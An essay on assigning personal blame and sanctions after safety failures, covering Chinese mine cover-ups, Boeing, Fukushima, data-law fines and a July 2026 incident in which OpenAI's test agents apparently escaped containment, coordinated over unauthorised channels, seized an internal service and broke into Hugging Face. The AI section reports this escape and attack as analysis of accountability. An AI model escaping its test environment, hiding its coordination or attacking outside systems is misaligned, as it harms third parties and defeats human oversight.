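On 14 July 2008, three weeks before the Beijing Olympics, an explosion at the illegal Lijiawa coal mine in Hebei province killed 34 miners and a rescuer. The New York Times' *Full of graft, China mining breeds death -- and secrecy* (2009) reports that the owner paid the families and had the bodies cremated, even when relatives wanted a burial. Local officials pretended to investigate, then issued a false report. China Daily's *Reporters face charges for mine coverup* (2009) reports that mine bosses allegedly paid journalists 2.6m yuan, about $380,000, to keep quiet.

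The cover-up kept the explosion from the public for 85 days. It began to fail in September, when somebody described the explosion on an internet chat site and the central government stepped in. Ryan, in *25 Chinese officials punished over mine deaths*, reports that the county's Party chief and the head of its government lost their posts. By November 2009, nearly 50 officials and ten journalists were facing prosecution. Nie (2009), in *Official gets 13 years for blast cover-up*, reports that a court later sentenced the Party chief to 13 years in prison for covering up the blast and having journalists bribed.

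Two weeks after the Lijiawa explosion, officials in neighbouring Shanxi also tried to hide an accident, saying that a natural landslide had killed 11 people. After another complaint on the internet, investigators found that rocks and waste from an iron mine had buried 41 villagers.

Fear of sanctions was probably part of the reason officials helped hide the 35 deaths at the Lijiawa mine. The New York Times explains that a disaster almost certainly damages an official's career, while a well-hidden one may never come out. Some officials also owned shares in the mines they supervised, and even a small mine could make about $900,000 a year. Without personal sanctions, the owner would still have hidden the deaths because the mine was illegal, though officials might have been less willing to help.

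These cases are also only the cover-ups that failed. Nobody knows how many succeeded, so the known cases can't show how common concealment is or whether sanctions have made it more common.

### A veto leaves nothing to work for

An official who can't hide an accident may try to make up for it. Yi Chen, Qiang He, Jiaqi Liu and Li-An Zhou (2025) studied this in 276 Chinese cities from 2015 to 2022. They compared what city governments did in the 28 days before and after each workplace accident that killed three or more people, a period short enough that slow changes in the economy should make little difference. SCCEI's *How Zero-Tolerance Accountability Rules Can Produce “Lying Flat” Officials*, a brief from a Stanford University research centre, summarises their results.

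Until 2018 such an accident damaged a local leader's career without ending it. In the weeks after an accident, new company registrations rose by about 9.7% and environmental penalties by about 2.8%. Officials could raise registrations by processing applications faster, and more new companies made the local economy look healthier. The increases were largest under younger mayors and those with better promotion prospects, who had the most to gain from repairing their records.

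In 2018 most provinces brought in the one-vote veto, which made such an accident an automatic bar to promotion. Once the veto was in place, neither registrations nor environmental penalties changed significantly after an accident.

Suppose a mayor has a 40% chance of promotion (the figures are invented). Under the old rules, a fatal accident cuts that chance to 20%, and a year of hard work on growth and pollution raises it to 30%. Under the veto, the accident cuts it to zero and hard work no longer raises it. The mayor therefore puts more effort into preventing an accident, which would now take away 40 percentage points instead of 20, but works less hard after one happens.

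Whether that is a worthwhile tradeoff depends on how many officials have an accident despite their best efforts. The brief counts 39 major accidents in 2022. If accidents continued at that rate and struck the 276 cities at random, about half would have at least one within five years. Accidents actually cluster in dangerous places, so fewer cities would be affected, but the veto would still leave many mayors with nothing to work for.

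The study's findings don't support the brief's conclusion that officials abandoned effort across all their tasks. The study found that officials no longer increased their effort after an accident, but it did not find that they did less than before the accident. If accidents also became much rarer after 2018, there were fewer to study, so a small increase in effort would have been harder to detect.

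Not all of the extra effort was useful. The average new company registered after an accident had less capital than usual, which suggests that officials were approving weak applications to improve their numbers. The environmental work was more useful, since sulphur dioxide emissions from monitored companies fell. China seems to have lost some real pollution control because of the veto, along with some pointless paperwork.

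### From 223 accidents to 39

SCCEI credits the veto with reducing major accidents by 83%, from 223 in 2017 to 39 in 2022. If the veto caused even half of that reduction, the benefit would easily outweigh some loss of enthusiasm among mayors.

But there is no comparison group, and the period includes the pandemic, when many workplaces were closed for weeks at a time. Xinhua's *Workplace safety in China improves in 2021* (2022) reports that the total number of workplace accidents fell by 9% that year and deaths by 4%. Xinhua's *China sees improving workplace safety performances in 2022* (2023) reports that accidents fell by 27% in 2022 and deaths by 23.6%. Most of those accidents presumably killed fewer than three people and could not have triggered the veto, so something else must have been reducing accidents as well.

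The improvement was also uneven. Caixin's *Nearly 9,000 People Die in Work Safety Incidents This Year, Ministry Says* (2022) reports 8,870 deaths in the first half of 2022, or about 49 a day. China Labour Bulletin's *Work safety* (2021) gives 75 a day for 2020. If the two counts are comparable, deaths fell by about a third in two years. But the Caixin article also reports a rising rate of incidents in coal mining and construction, two of the most dangerous industries.

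Officials can also try to manipulate the death count that triggers the veto, since an accident with three deaths can end a mayor's hopes of promotion but one with two does not. As in the death-ceiling test, researchers could check whether accidents with exactly two deaths became unusually common after 2018. If they did, some of the improvement is probably false.

The evidence that a veto can work is better for pollution. In *The Role of Career Incentives in Environmental Regulation*, Wu, Feng and Ma used difference-in-differences on 286 Chinese cities and found that an environmental veto significantly reduced industrial sulphur dioxide emissions but slowed economic growth somewhat. But a mayor can cut emissions by closing a factory and can track the total through the year. Fatal accidents are rarer and depend more on luck, so a safety veto will punish more officials who did their jobs properly.

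### Inspectors who would rather not look

Officials can also do less before anything has gone wrong. Biddulph (2019), in *The Impact of Transparency and Accountability Mechanisms on Bureaucratic Inertia*, uses Chinese work safety regulation to examine officials' fear that doing more puts them at greater risk of being sanctioned. A well-connected company can challenge an inspector's decision in court or before a higher authority. If the company wins, the inspector may be personally sanctioned as well as overruled. Inspectors who expect such a challenge impose fewer and milder penalties on companies.

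Inspectors can also lose their posts for failing to deal promptly with a hazard they have found. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but together they give inspectors a good reason to avoid finding hazards.

Xi Jinping has treated inaction as a breach of Party discipline and called for the Party to investigate and punish it. This could get some lazy officials to work, but an official can look busy without inspecting anything dangerous. It also adds another sanction to a system in which sanctions already contribute to inaction. Biddulph also blames understaffed agencies and local governments that put growth ahead of enforcement, so more inspectors and firmer political support might help more than another penalty.

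### Bulletproof documents

People who fear a sanction but cannot hide an accident or avoid the work may prepare their defence in advance. In March 2022, just over a month after South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect, a worker quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* said everyone on site was busy preparing documents to protect the chief executive. A safety manager at a construction site said the only thing that had increased was the paperwork headquarters wanted.

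The Act's design encourages this. Prosecutors must prove a link between a management failure and the death, and law firms were already building their defences around that requirement. A chief executive with a thick file of risk assessments can argue that management did its part and that the accident had some other cause.

This evidence is thin because it comes from a few unnamed people in the first weeks of a new law. Some extra paperwork was also inevitable, and even desirable, since a company can hardly manage dangers it has never written down. The complaint that people were still dying after a month is almost no evidence of whether the documents would help in the long run.

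Documents are useful if they change what happens on site. A risk assessment that leads a builder to fix a scaffold is worth the hour it takes. Getting 50 workers to sign that they have read a manual is probably a waste of an hour that the safety manager could have spent looking at the scaffold. Inspectors can tell the difference fairly easily by picking a few dangers from the company's files and checking on site what has been done about them.

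Fear can also lead people to write fewer useful documents. Someone who writes reassuring memos with a future trial in mind will probably avoid writing alarming ones, like the safety memo that Don Blankenship dreaded having to hand over. Courts can counter this by giving little weight to generic documents, as the South Korean Supreme Court did in the Aricell case, and by treating a prompt response to a written warning as strong evidence in the manager's favour.

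### What could make hiding an accident a bad bet

An official who has just learned of a fatal accident can report it or hide it. If the official cares only about the sanction, reporting is the better choice when

R < q × C

where R is the cost to the official of reporting, q is the probability that someone discovers the cover-up, and C is the total sanction if they do. The table uses invented figures.

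| Policy | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Better choice for the official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1m yuan | 20% of 3m = 0.6m yuan | Hide |
| Double the sanction for a cover-up | 1m yuan | 20% of 6m = 1.2m yuan | Report |
| Halve the sanction for prompt reporting | 0.5m yuan | 20% of 3m = 0.6m yuan | Report |
| Discover twice as many cover-ups | 1m yuan | 40% of 3m = 1.2m yuan | Report |

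A veto makes cover-ups harder to deter. If it raises the cost of reporting an incident to 2m yuan, the sanction for a cover-up would have to exceed 10m yuan to deter one, assuming the rate of discovery stays the same.

A heavier penalty for concealment than for the accident is the easiest of these changes to pass into law, but the Chinese cases are not encouraging. Reuters' *China coal mine owner gets life for cover-up* (2007) reports that a mine owner received a life sentence for a gas blast that killed 21 people and for covering it up by sending his miners home and destroying evidence. The Lijiawa cover-up began little more than a year later. One failure doesn't prove that the penalty deterred nobody, but it fits the evidence on ordinary crime that harsher penalties deter little more when people don't expect to be caught. A very heavy penalty also gives someone who has already hidden an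 accident a strong reason to keep hiding it. The penalty should therefore rise with each week of silence, so that confessing late is still better than never confessing.

There is more support for giving credit for early disclosure. Danish air traffic controllers filed far more reports after a law gave them immunity, although the same law also made reporting compulsory. For executives, the credit should reduce the personal sanction but not let them keep a bonus or profit earned by breaking the rule. The deadline for disclosure should also be short, because disclosure adds little once a journalist already knows about the incident.

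A single insider can expose what officials hide. Both of the cover-ups in 2008 failed after someone posted about them on the internet. China's safety agency has offered hotlines and rewards for informants, but a miner's wife told The New York Times that nobody had dared report the Lijiawa explosion because the owner was so powerful. Families there had received large payments as well as threats, so a reward would have had to compete with hush money. These cases don't show how many more people would come forward if the law protected them. Legal protection won't reassure someone who wants to report local officials if those same officials enforce it, so informants need to be able to go to an authority outside the area.

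Independent checks can uncover hidden incidents without relying on insiders' courage or honesty. The best evidence for them is indirect. Fisman and Wang found the least manipulation in fires and multiple-death accidents, which are easier for outsiders to see. Governments could make other deaths as visible by checking accident reports against hospital and burial records, and by counting victims who die within a month of an accident rather than a week. But outsiders can also cheat, as did auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat who, according to research Fisman and Wang cite, manipulated pollution data from the factories they audited. The company under inspection should therefore not choose the auditor or control the fee.

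Some incidents leave no physical signs that an outsider would notice. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it. When incidents are that hard to detect, governments have to rely more on informants and on reduced penalties for those who disclose incidents.

Graded sanctions that let people recover their careers have the most direct evidence as a remedy for lost effort. In one study, Chinese officials worked harder after an accident when they could still recover their prospects, and stopped doing so when they could not. The study did not measure concealment, but milder sanctions should also reduce the temptation to hide an accident, because officials have less to lose by reporting it.

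A milder sanction gives officials less reason to prevent accidents, but a government can limit this drawback by basing the sanction on what the official did. An official who ignored warnings might lose the post, while one who took reasonable care might have to wait two years for promotion or face no sanction. The government would then use permanent bans mainly for people who hid the accident or falsified the death toll.

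## Which person is responsible?

To sanction people for what they did, a government first has to work out who did what. This can be hard even when every record survives and every witness is honest, because dozens of people may each have contributed a little to the accident.

### The problem of many hands

So many officials contribute to a modern government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Companies have the same problem.

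Suppose a chemical plant leaks gas and ten people die. A fitter had used the wrong seal because the storeroom had run out of the right one. A buyer had delayed the order to save money, without knowing what the seal was for. An engineer knew the seal was important but had not heard about the delay. The plant manager had halved the inspections on a consultant's advice. If any of them had acted differently, the ten people might have lived. But no one both knew about the danger and controlled enough of the work to deserve the blame for all ten deaths.

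Thompson thought individuals could still be responsible in such cases. He rejected two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the organisation collectively, because he thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission helped to cause the result, and whether that person acted willingly, which usually means without compulsion or ignorance. The buyer helped to cause the leak but can plead ignorance, which is a good excuse only if the buyer had no reason to ask what the seal was for.

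The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that a group can be responsible for an outcome even though none of its members is. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Braham and van Hees reply that such conclusions are too hasty. At the chemical plant, it would be more accurate to hold each person responsible for something smaller than ten deaths, such as failing to ask a question or cutting the inspections. Graded sanctions can reflect this, with a reprimand for the buyer and a lost bonus for the manager, whereas a court hearing a charge of causing ten deaths must either punish the defendant far too severely or not at all.

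### Three people to blame

Investigators who have to name somebody usually choose one of three people.

| Whom to blame | The reason | The error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| The person who acted | Their act led most directly to the harm | Punishing a junior worker for conditions that other people created |
| The person who could have prevented it | They had the power to stop it and didn't use it | Punishing someone for missing a danger that became obvious only afterwards |
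| The person who held the post | They accepted the duty along with the salary | Punishing someone who knew nothing and could have done nothing |

Most schemes in use combine these answers. Under both the responsible corporate officer doctrine and the British banking regime, responsibility depends first on who held the post and then on what that person could have done.

Blaming the wrong person matters more for some sanctions than for others. A board can reasonably remove a chief executive after a disaster without proving that they did anything wrong, because nobody has a right to run a large company. Imprisoning someone requires a much stronger reason than the job they held.

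### Blame on the nearest operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks that the person who acted gets too much of the blame when a machine did most of the work. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and Elish argues that the operator of an automated system similarly absorbs the blame. This protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary from EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

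In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians away from a crossing, and they had set the car's own emergency braking to switch off when the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez had been looking at her phone, so there were grounds to charge her, but the engineers' decisions also contributed to the death and no engineer was charged.

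Mark Forkner's case at Boeing was similar, although he never operated the aircraft that crashed. He was chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, a mid-level job in which he dealt with the FAA, the aviation regulator, over how much training pilots would need. Boeing's engineers had extended MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, so that it could push the aircraft's nose down at low speeds. The FAA officials responsible for training did not know about the change, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The software later contributed to both MAX crashes.

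Federal prosecutors charged Forkner in October 2021 with deceiving the FAA. Their best-known evidence was a 2016 message in which he told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers argued that the engineers had never told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. A judge dismissed two of the six counts before trial. In March 2022 the jury took less than two hours to acquit him of the other four.

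Prosecutors charged nobody else at Boeing over the MAX. The company agreed in 2021 to pay about $2.5bn, most of it compensation for airlines. Its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, admitted no wrongdoing but paid $1m to settle a civil case about what he had told investors after the first crash.

The choice of charge largely determined who the defendant would be. A fraud charge requires someone who made false statements to the regulator or hid things from it, and talking to the regulator was Forkner's job. The people who let MCAS rely on a single sensor may have made a much worse decision, but it wasn't fraud unless they also deceived somebody about it. Forkner's acquittal doesn't prove that more senior people were guilty.

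### Fukushima and the 15.7-metre estimate

Blaming people at the top has its own difficulties. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone at the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), but a citizens' panel forced a trial of three former executives, Tsunehisa Katsumata, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro. They were accused of negligently causing the deaths of 44 people, mostly hospital patients who died during or after the evacuation.

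The case against the TEPCO executives looked strong. In 2008, the company's staff used an official 2002 earthquake assessment to calculate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the plant, which stood 10 metres above the sea. Muto asked a society of civil engineers to study the method further, and TEPCO built no new defences in the meantime.

The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the High Court agreed in 2023. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro in March 2025, after Katsumata had died. The executives plainly had the power to act, but the judges thought they had no duty to shut the plant down, because the 2002 assessment was too unreliable a basis for foreseeing such a large tsunami.

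Other judges disagreed about nearly the same evidence. When shareholders sued, the Tokyo District Court found in 2022 that the assessment was reliable enough and ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen. The High Court reversed the decision in June 2025. Executives can hardly know in advance whether they must act on a warning if courts still disagree about it more than ten years later.

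The acquittals make some sense because shutting down the plant would have been a drastic step. Closing a nuclear plant requires strong evidence, but much weaker evidence would justify making doors watertight or moving backup generators uphill. It is disputed whether such measures would have prevented the meltdowns. Still, a court should ask which precautions the warning justified at the time, starting with the cheapest. Otherwise an executive can respond to every alarming estimate by commissioning another study.

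### Outcome luck

Nobody would have put Muto on trial for his 2008 decision if there had been no tsunami. Philosophers call this "outcome luck". When two executives break the same rule and only one breach ends in harm, sanctions triggered by harm fall on only one of them because of this luck.

The argument for treating two executives alike when only one's breach led to harm is that both made the same choice with the same information. Neither controlled what happened next, so the harm is not evidence that one was more careless than the other. Judges and juries also find it hard to ignore a disaster when they decide how obvious the danger was. This problem does not arise when an inspector finds the breach before anything happens.

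Three arguments support treating breaches that cause harm differently from those that don't. Harm may be evidence that a breach was more dangerous. For example, a gas explosion is more likely in a mine with more gas. Victims and their families have a claim that nobody has after a harmless breach. A government with few inspectors can investigate most disasters but not most breaches.

In 1989 the philosopher David Lewis offered another defence of punishing people more when harm follows. He compared it to a lottery, in which everyone who breaks the rule runs the same risk of a heavy penalty and chance determines who receives it. On this view, two executives who commit the same breach are treated equally even if only one breach leads to an explosion, because both faced the same risk. But equal risk doesn't make the penalty itself fair. If ten years in prison would be too much for the breach alone,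 it is hard to see why an explosion that the executive didn't control should make it right.

The two kinds of sanction can carry the same expected penalty. Suppose 1,000 executives skip a required test and 1% of these breaches cause a disaster.

| | Harm-triggered | Breach-triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Executives sanctioned | 10, one for each disaster | 200, if inspectors find a fifth of the breaches |
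| Fine for each | $5m | $250,000 |
| Expected cost of skipping the test | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Deterrence research suggests that the smaller, more likely fine would work better, and more executives could afford it. It would also avoid ruining ten people for something that 990 others did too. It requires paying for inspections, but these also find dangers in time to remove them.

It is probably best to base the personal sanction mainly on the breach and leave most of the cost of the harm to the company, which can compensate the victims. A heavier personal sanction after harm is reasonable if the investigation shows that the executive knew about the greater danger.

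### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best-documented AI incident of this kind. The facts below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report OpenAI published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI did or knew | What they have not made public |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | The company ran them with reduced safeguards and without the monitoring of models' reasoning that it used elsewhere | Who approved this, and whether anyone objected |
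| Late May | An internal team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel, and cases of forbidden internet access | Whom the team told |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to a test and advised that it need not stop | Whether anyone senior saw the advice |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and blocked the known routes | Why the leaders of the response did not know the significance of the unauthorised communication |
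| 7 July | The tests resumed | Who approved the restart |

The break-in happened between 11 and 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not find out for about a week. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI's account does not name the people who made these decisions or say that any of them broke a company rule, though OpenAI admits that it should have responded earlier to some of the signals. The outside investigation can't supply this information. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents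 in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

No one in charge has received a public sanction. In early October OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and did not connect the dismissals with the attack. The three dispute the company's account and say that colleagues are now afraid to speak up. The dismissals therefore can't count as a sanction for the incident, and if the three are right about their colleagues, staff may be slower to raise the next warning.

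The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, is against two OpenAI organisations and 100 unnamed defendants, but names no executive. The state may identify the unnamed defendants later, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state wants court orders, repayment of any improper profits and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's suit against Sam Altman began before the attack and concerns harm to ChatGPT's users.

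### Whom to blame at OpenAI

No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the person who acted would have to be someone close to the tests. The obvious candidates are the on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the run could continue. They knew agents were communicating through an unauthorised channel, so the advice was a mistake. But OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests the staff had little to guide them in June. Punishing them would be a good example of Elish's crumple zone, unless they ignored a written instruction to stop.

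The person who approved the restart on 7 July is a better candidate. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of one of its internal services only days before. Waiting another week or turning on the monitoring would have caused little disruption, whereas TEPCO's executives would have had to shut down a power station based on a disputed estimate.

Even so, that person may have a fair defence. The responders had blocked the routes they knew about, and the leaders of the response did not understand how the agents had been working together. The person might deserve no sanction if they asked what the agents had been doing and received a reassuring answer, but if they never asked, they made roughly the same mistake as Carlos Abarca at TSB. The published documents don't show which happened, or even whether one person made the decision.

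It is also unclear who held the relevant post. Altman was chief executive throughout, but nothing public shows that he knew about the warnings. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that in early July, before the company knew about the attack, the head of safety systems told staff he was leaving. An interim head was to take over, in a reorganisation that also changed who the safety teams reported to. Blaming whoever held the post on the day of the break-in would be close to arbitrary.

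In the memo announcing the change, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that faster training had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever before. This shows that senior people knew safety work was becoming harder to coordinate, but not that they knew about the team that saw the warning signs in May. A court would need much more than evidence of a general worry to convict anyone.

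The public record therefore contains too little evidence to justify sanctioning any individual, but enough for investigators to decide whom to interview. An inquiry should begin with the person who approved the restart and the managers of the team that noticed the problem in May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the research organisation behind the outside investigation, wants independent researchers to examine how such behaviour arises and whether the developer's remedies would work. To judge people as well as models, investigators would also need emails, approval records and the power to question managers.

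### Intent and foresight

Prosecutors usually prove intent from what a defendant said or did. If a manager tells an employee to break into a rival's computers, the instruction is evidence of the manager's intent. OpenAI's staff gave the agents a test, but the agents themselves chose Hugging Face as the target. Their recorded reasoning may explain why they attacked it, but it isn't evidence of what a manager wanted.

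Foresight is also difficult, because nobody can yet calculate what an agent will do when it meets an impossible task the way an engineer can calculate the load at which a beam will fail. A manager may know that a model sometimes cheats without expecting it to attack another company. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators describes being surprised despite working on exactly this kind of risk. An executive could plausibly say that they did not expect the attack either.

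The law does not usually require a person to foresee the exact course of events. A driver who speeds through a town can be at fault without knowing which pedestrian will step into the road. For a test of hacking ability, the fair question is whether a manager could foresee that AI agents might escape and damage someone's computers, not whether anyone could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face over a weekend in July.

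Managers should also consider the risk of the whole test, not only of each agent. If a company runs 20,000 agents and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 86%. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. The agents also shared what they learned, so one agent's success made the next one's more likely. A manager who knows that the risk is small for each agent but doesn't account for the number of agents has overlooked something basic.

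California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI replied, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. This is a reasonable complaint about unequal treatment but a poor defence on foreseeability, because if every major lab has identified the problem, executives will find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen it.

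Earlier incidents are the strongest evidence of foresight if the person facing sanctions knew about them. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and it had made only 27 of these cases public. But OpenAI may have discovered some of them only when it went back through old records, and an incident that nobody noticed until August can't show what an executive knew in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes more useful evidence, because employees noticed the signs as they appeared in May and June.

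The problem of many hands also applies here, because a company can have all the necessary knowledge while no individual does. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, an American appeals court allowed a jury to convict the bank by adding together what different employees knew, but a court can't convict a person that way. If one team at OpenAI knew about the unauthorised channel and someone else approved the restart, the company may have known enough to foresee the attack even though neither the team nor the person who approved the restart did.

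Executives will find this defence much harder to use after the summer of 2026. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August and called the attack a warning shot "for us and for the world". Other developers have disclosed similar break-ins. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A chief executive who now runs a similar test without monitoring has had ample warning, and would probably meet the "had reason to know" standard in the Hawley–Murphy bill.

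A developer that reports an incident creates evidence against its executives if something similar happens again, which discourages reporting. A regulator could reduce this problem by sending a short notice of every serious incident to a named executive at each developer. Because every developer would receive it, the notice would not put the company that reported the incident at a disadvantage to its competitors. Like the FDA's letter to Park, it would also make it hard for an executive to plead ignorance later.

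## Application to rules on compute, data and deployment

Some governments can already sanction individuals under rules that apply to AI companies. Data rules limit the personal information a company may collect and require it to protect what it holds. Compute rules restrict sales of the most advanced chips and, in a few places, require developers to report very large training runs. Deployment rules cover what a company must do before and after people start using its system. Authorities have punished or prosecuted people under all three, but rarely senior managers at frontier developers.

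### Fines and bans under China's data laws

Developers often train AI models on personal information, which in China brings them under the Personal Information Protection Law. Under Article 66, as translated in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, a regulator can fine the managers and staff directly responsible for a violation between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. In grave cases the fine is between 100,000 and 1m yuan, and the regulator can also temporarily ban the person from serving as a director, senior manager or data protection officer. The regulator doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. If a public body fails to protect data, its superiors must discipline the officials responsible.

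Inspectors can prove many of these breaches without understanding how a model works. For example, a company that handles a lot of personal information must appoint someone to oversee its protection and give the regulator that person's name. Before it uses sensitive information, it must assess the effect on the people concerned and keep the assessment for at least three years. A company that cannot produce the assessment when an inspector asks for it has broken the law.

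The best-known case is Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. Webster (2022) translated the regulator's decision and its answers to journalists in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*. In July 2022, after a year's investigation, the regulator fined Didi 8.026bn yuan and its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and president, Jean Liu, 1m yuan each. It counted 16 violations, including illegally collecting almost 12m screenshots from users' phones and storing about 58m drivers' identity numbers in plain text.

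The regulator described in detail what Didi had done, but publicly explained its fines on Cheng and Liu in one sentence, saying they had "management responsibility" for the illegal activities. It did not say what either had known or decided. A regulator that needs to prove so little can easily punish a company's top executives, including one who tried to stop the breach. The regulator in this case also kept part of the evidence secret on grounds of national security, so outsiders can't judge whether the fines were fair.

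Each executive paid the most that Article 66 allows. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022) puts the company's fine at over 4% of its annual revenue, close to the legal maximum of 5%. Cheng owned roughly 6.5% of Didi when it went public in 2021. If he still held those shares, his part of the company's fine was about 520m yuan, or 520 times his personal fine. The regulator did not announce a ban, which would have been a much more serious personal sanction.

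China's Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, is more lenient towards managers who have not yet caused harm. The figures below come from a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| What happened | Fine on the company | Fine on each responsible person |
|---|---|---|
| The company neglected its security duties | Up to 50,000 yuan | None |
| It refused to correct the problem, or harm followed | 50,000–500,000 yuan | 10,000–100,000 yuan |
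| Severe harm, such as a large data leak | 500,000–2m yuan | 50,000–200,000 yuan |
| Exceptionally severe harm, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | 2m–10m yuan | 200,000–1m yuan |

(Operators of critical infrastructure pay higher company fines in the first two cases.) A manager whose company has poor security therefore risks no personal fine at the first inspection, as long as nothing has gone wrong and the company then complies. This gives the manager little reason to spend money on security before then. The amendment also added an article on AI, but according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026), this article mainly promises state support for research, training data and computing power.

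The job bans in China's Cybersecurity Law apply only to people who attack networks or help others do so. Police can detain these people for up to 15 days even if they have committed no crime. They are also banned from working in network security management for five years, or for life if they receive a criminal punishment. If a company is the attacker, police can punish the managers responsible in the same way. It is unclear whether the law would treat an unplanned break-in by a company's AI agents, like the one at Hugging Face, as an attack by the company. Foreign developers could also be affected, because the law now covers any conduct abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity.

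Mondaq notes that the amended law allows lighter penalties for violators who report misconduct that regulators didn't know about, which is useful because outsiders may never notice a data theft.

### Drizly and Uber

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, usually relies on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. It generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It can issue an order, and a court can then impose a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation of it.

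In 2020 a hacker stole the data of about 2.5 million customers of Drizly, an alcohol delivery company. The hacker got in through the account of an executive who had reused an old password. Drizly had given the executive access to its code repository for a one-day event in 2018 and never withdrawn it. The company already knew its security was weak because, also in 2018, an employee had posted its cloud login details online and intruders had used its servers to mine cryptocurrency. The FTC alleged that the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, had hired senior people for finance, law and marketing but nobody to take charge of security.

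The FTC's final order of January 2023 binds Rellas as well as Drizly. If he becomes chief executive or majority owner of another company that collects information from more than 25,000 people, or a senior officer responsible for its security, he must make sure it has a proper security programme. The order does not penalise him if he runs his next company well, so it is a good sanction for a manager who may simply have had the wrong priorities. An AI regulator could copy it by requiring an executive to commission outside tests of containment at any future developer.

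One of the four commissioners, Christine Wilson, objected to naming Rellas. She argued that a chief executive must choose which of many problems deserve attention, and that the FTC was substituting its judgement for his. Her objection would be stronger if Drizly had not had the earlier incident. Rellas settled, so no court tested the case against him.

Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, was convicted of concealing a breach. In November 2016 he learned that hackers had taken the records of 57 million riders and drivers. Ten days earlier he had testified to the FTC, which was investigating Uber's security after a previous breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a program meant for researchers who report software flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Nobody told the FTC until a new chief executive found out the following year.

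A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of hiding a serious crime. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Sullivan would almost certainly not have faced prosecution for the hack itself. Prosecutors did not have to settle the difficult question of how good Uber's security should have been, because they had false agreements, the payment and a regulator who had asked for the truth. Lying leaves better evidence than poor judgement, and this also determines who gets punished. Evidence at the trial indicated that Uber's chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick, knew about the plan to pay, yet prosecutors charged only Sullivan, who had been dealing with the FTC. Boeing's Mark Forkner was in a similar position.

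### Smuggled chips

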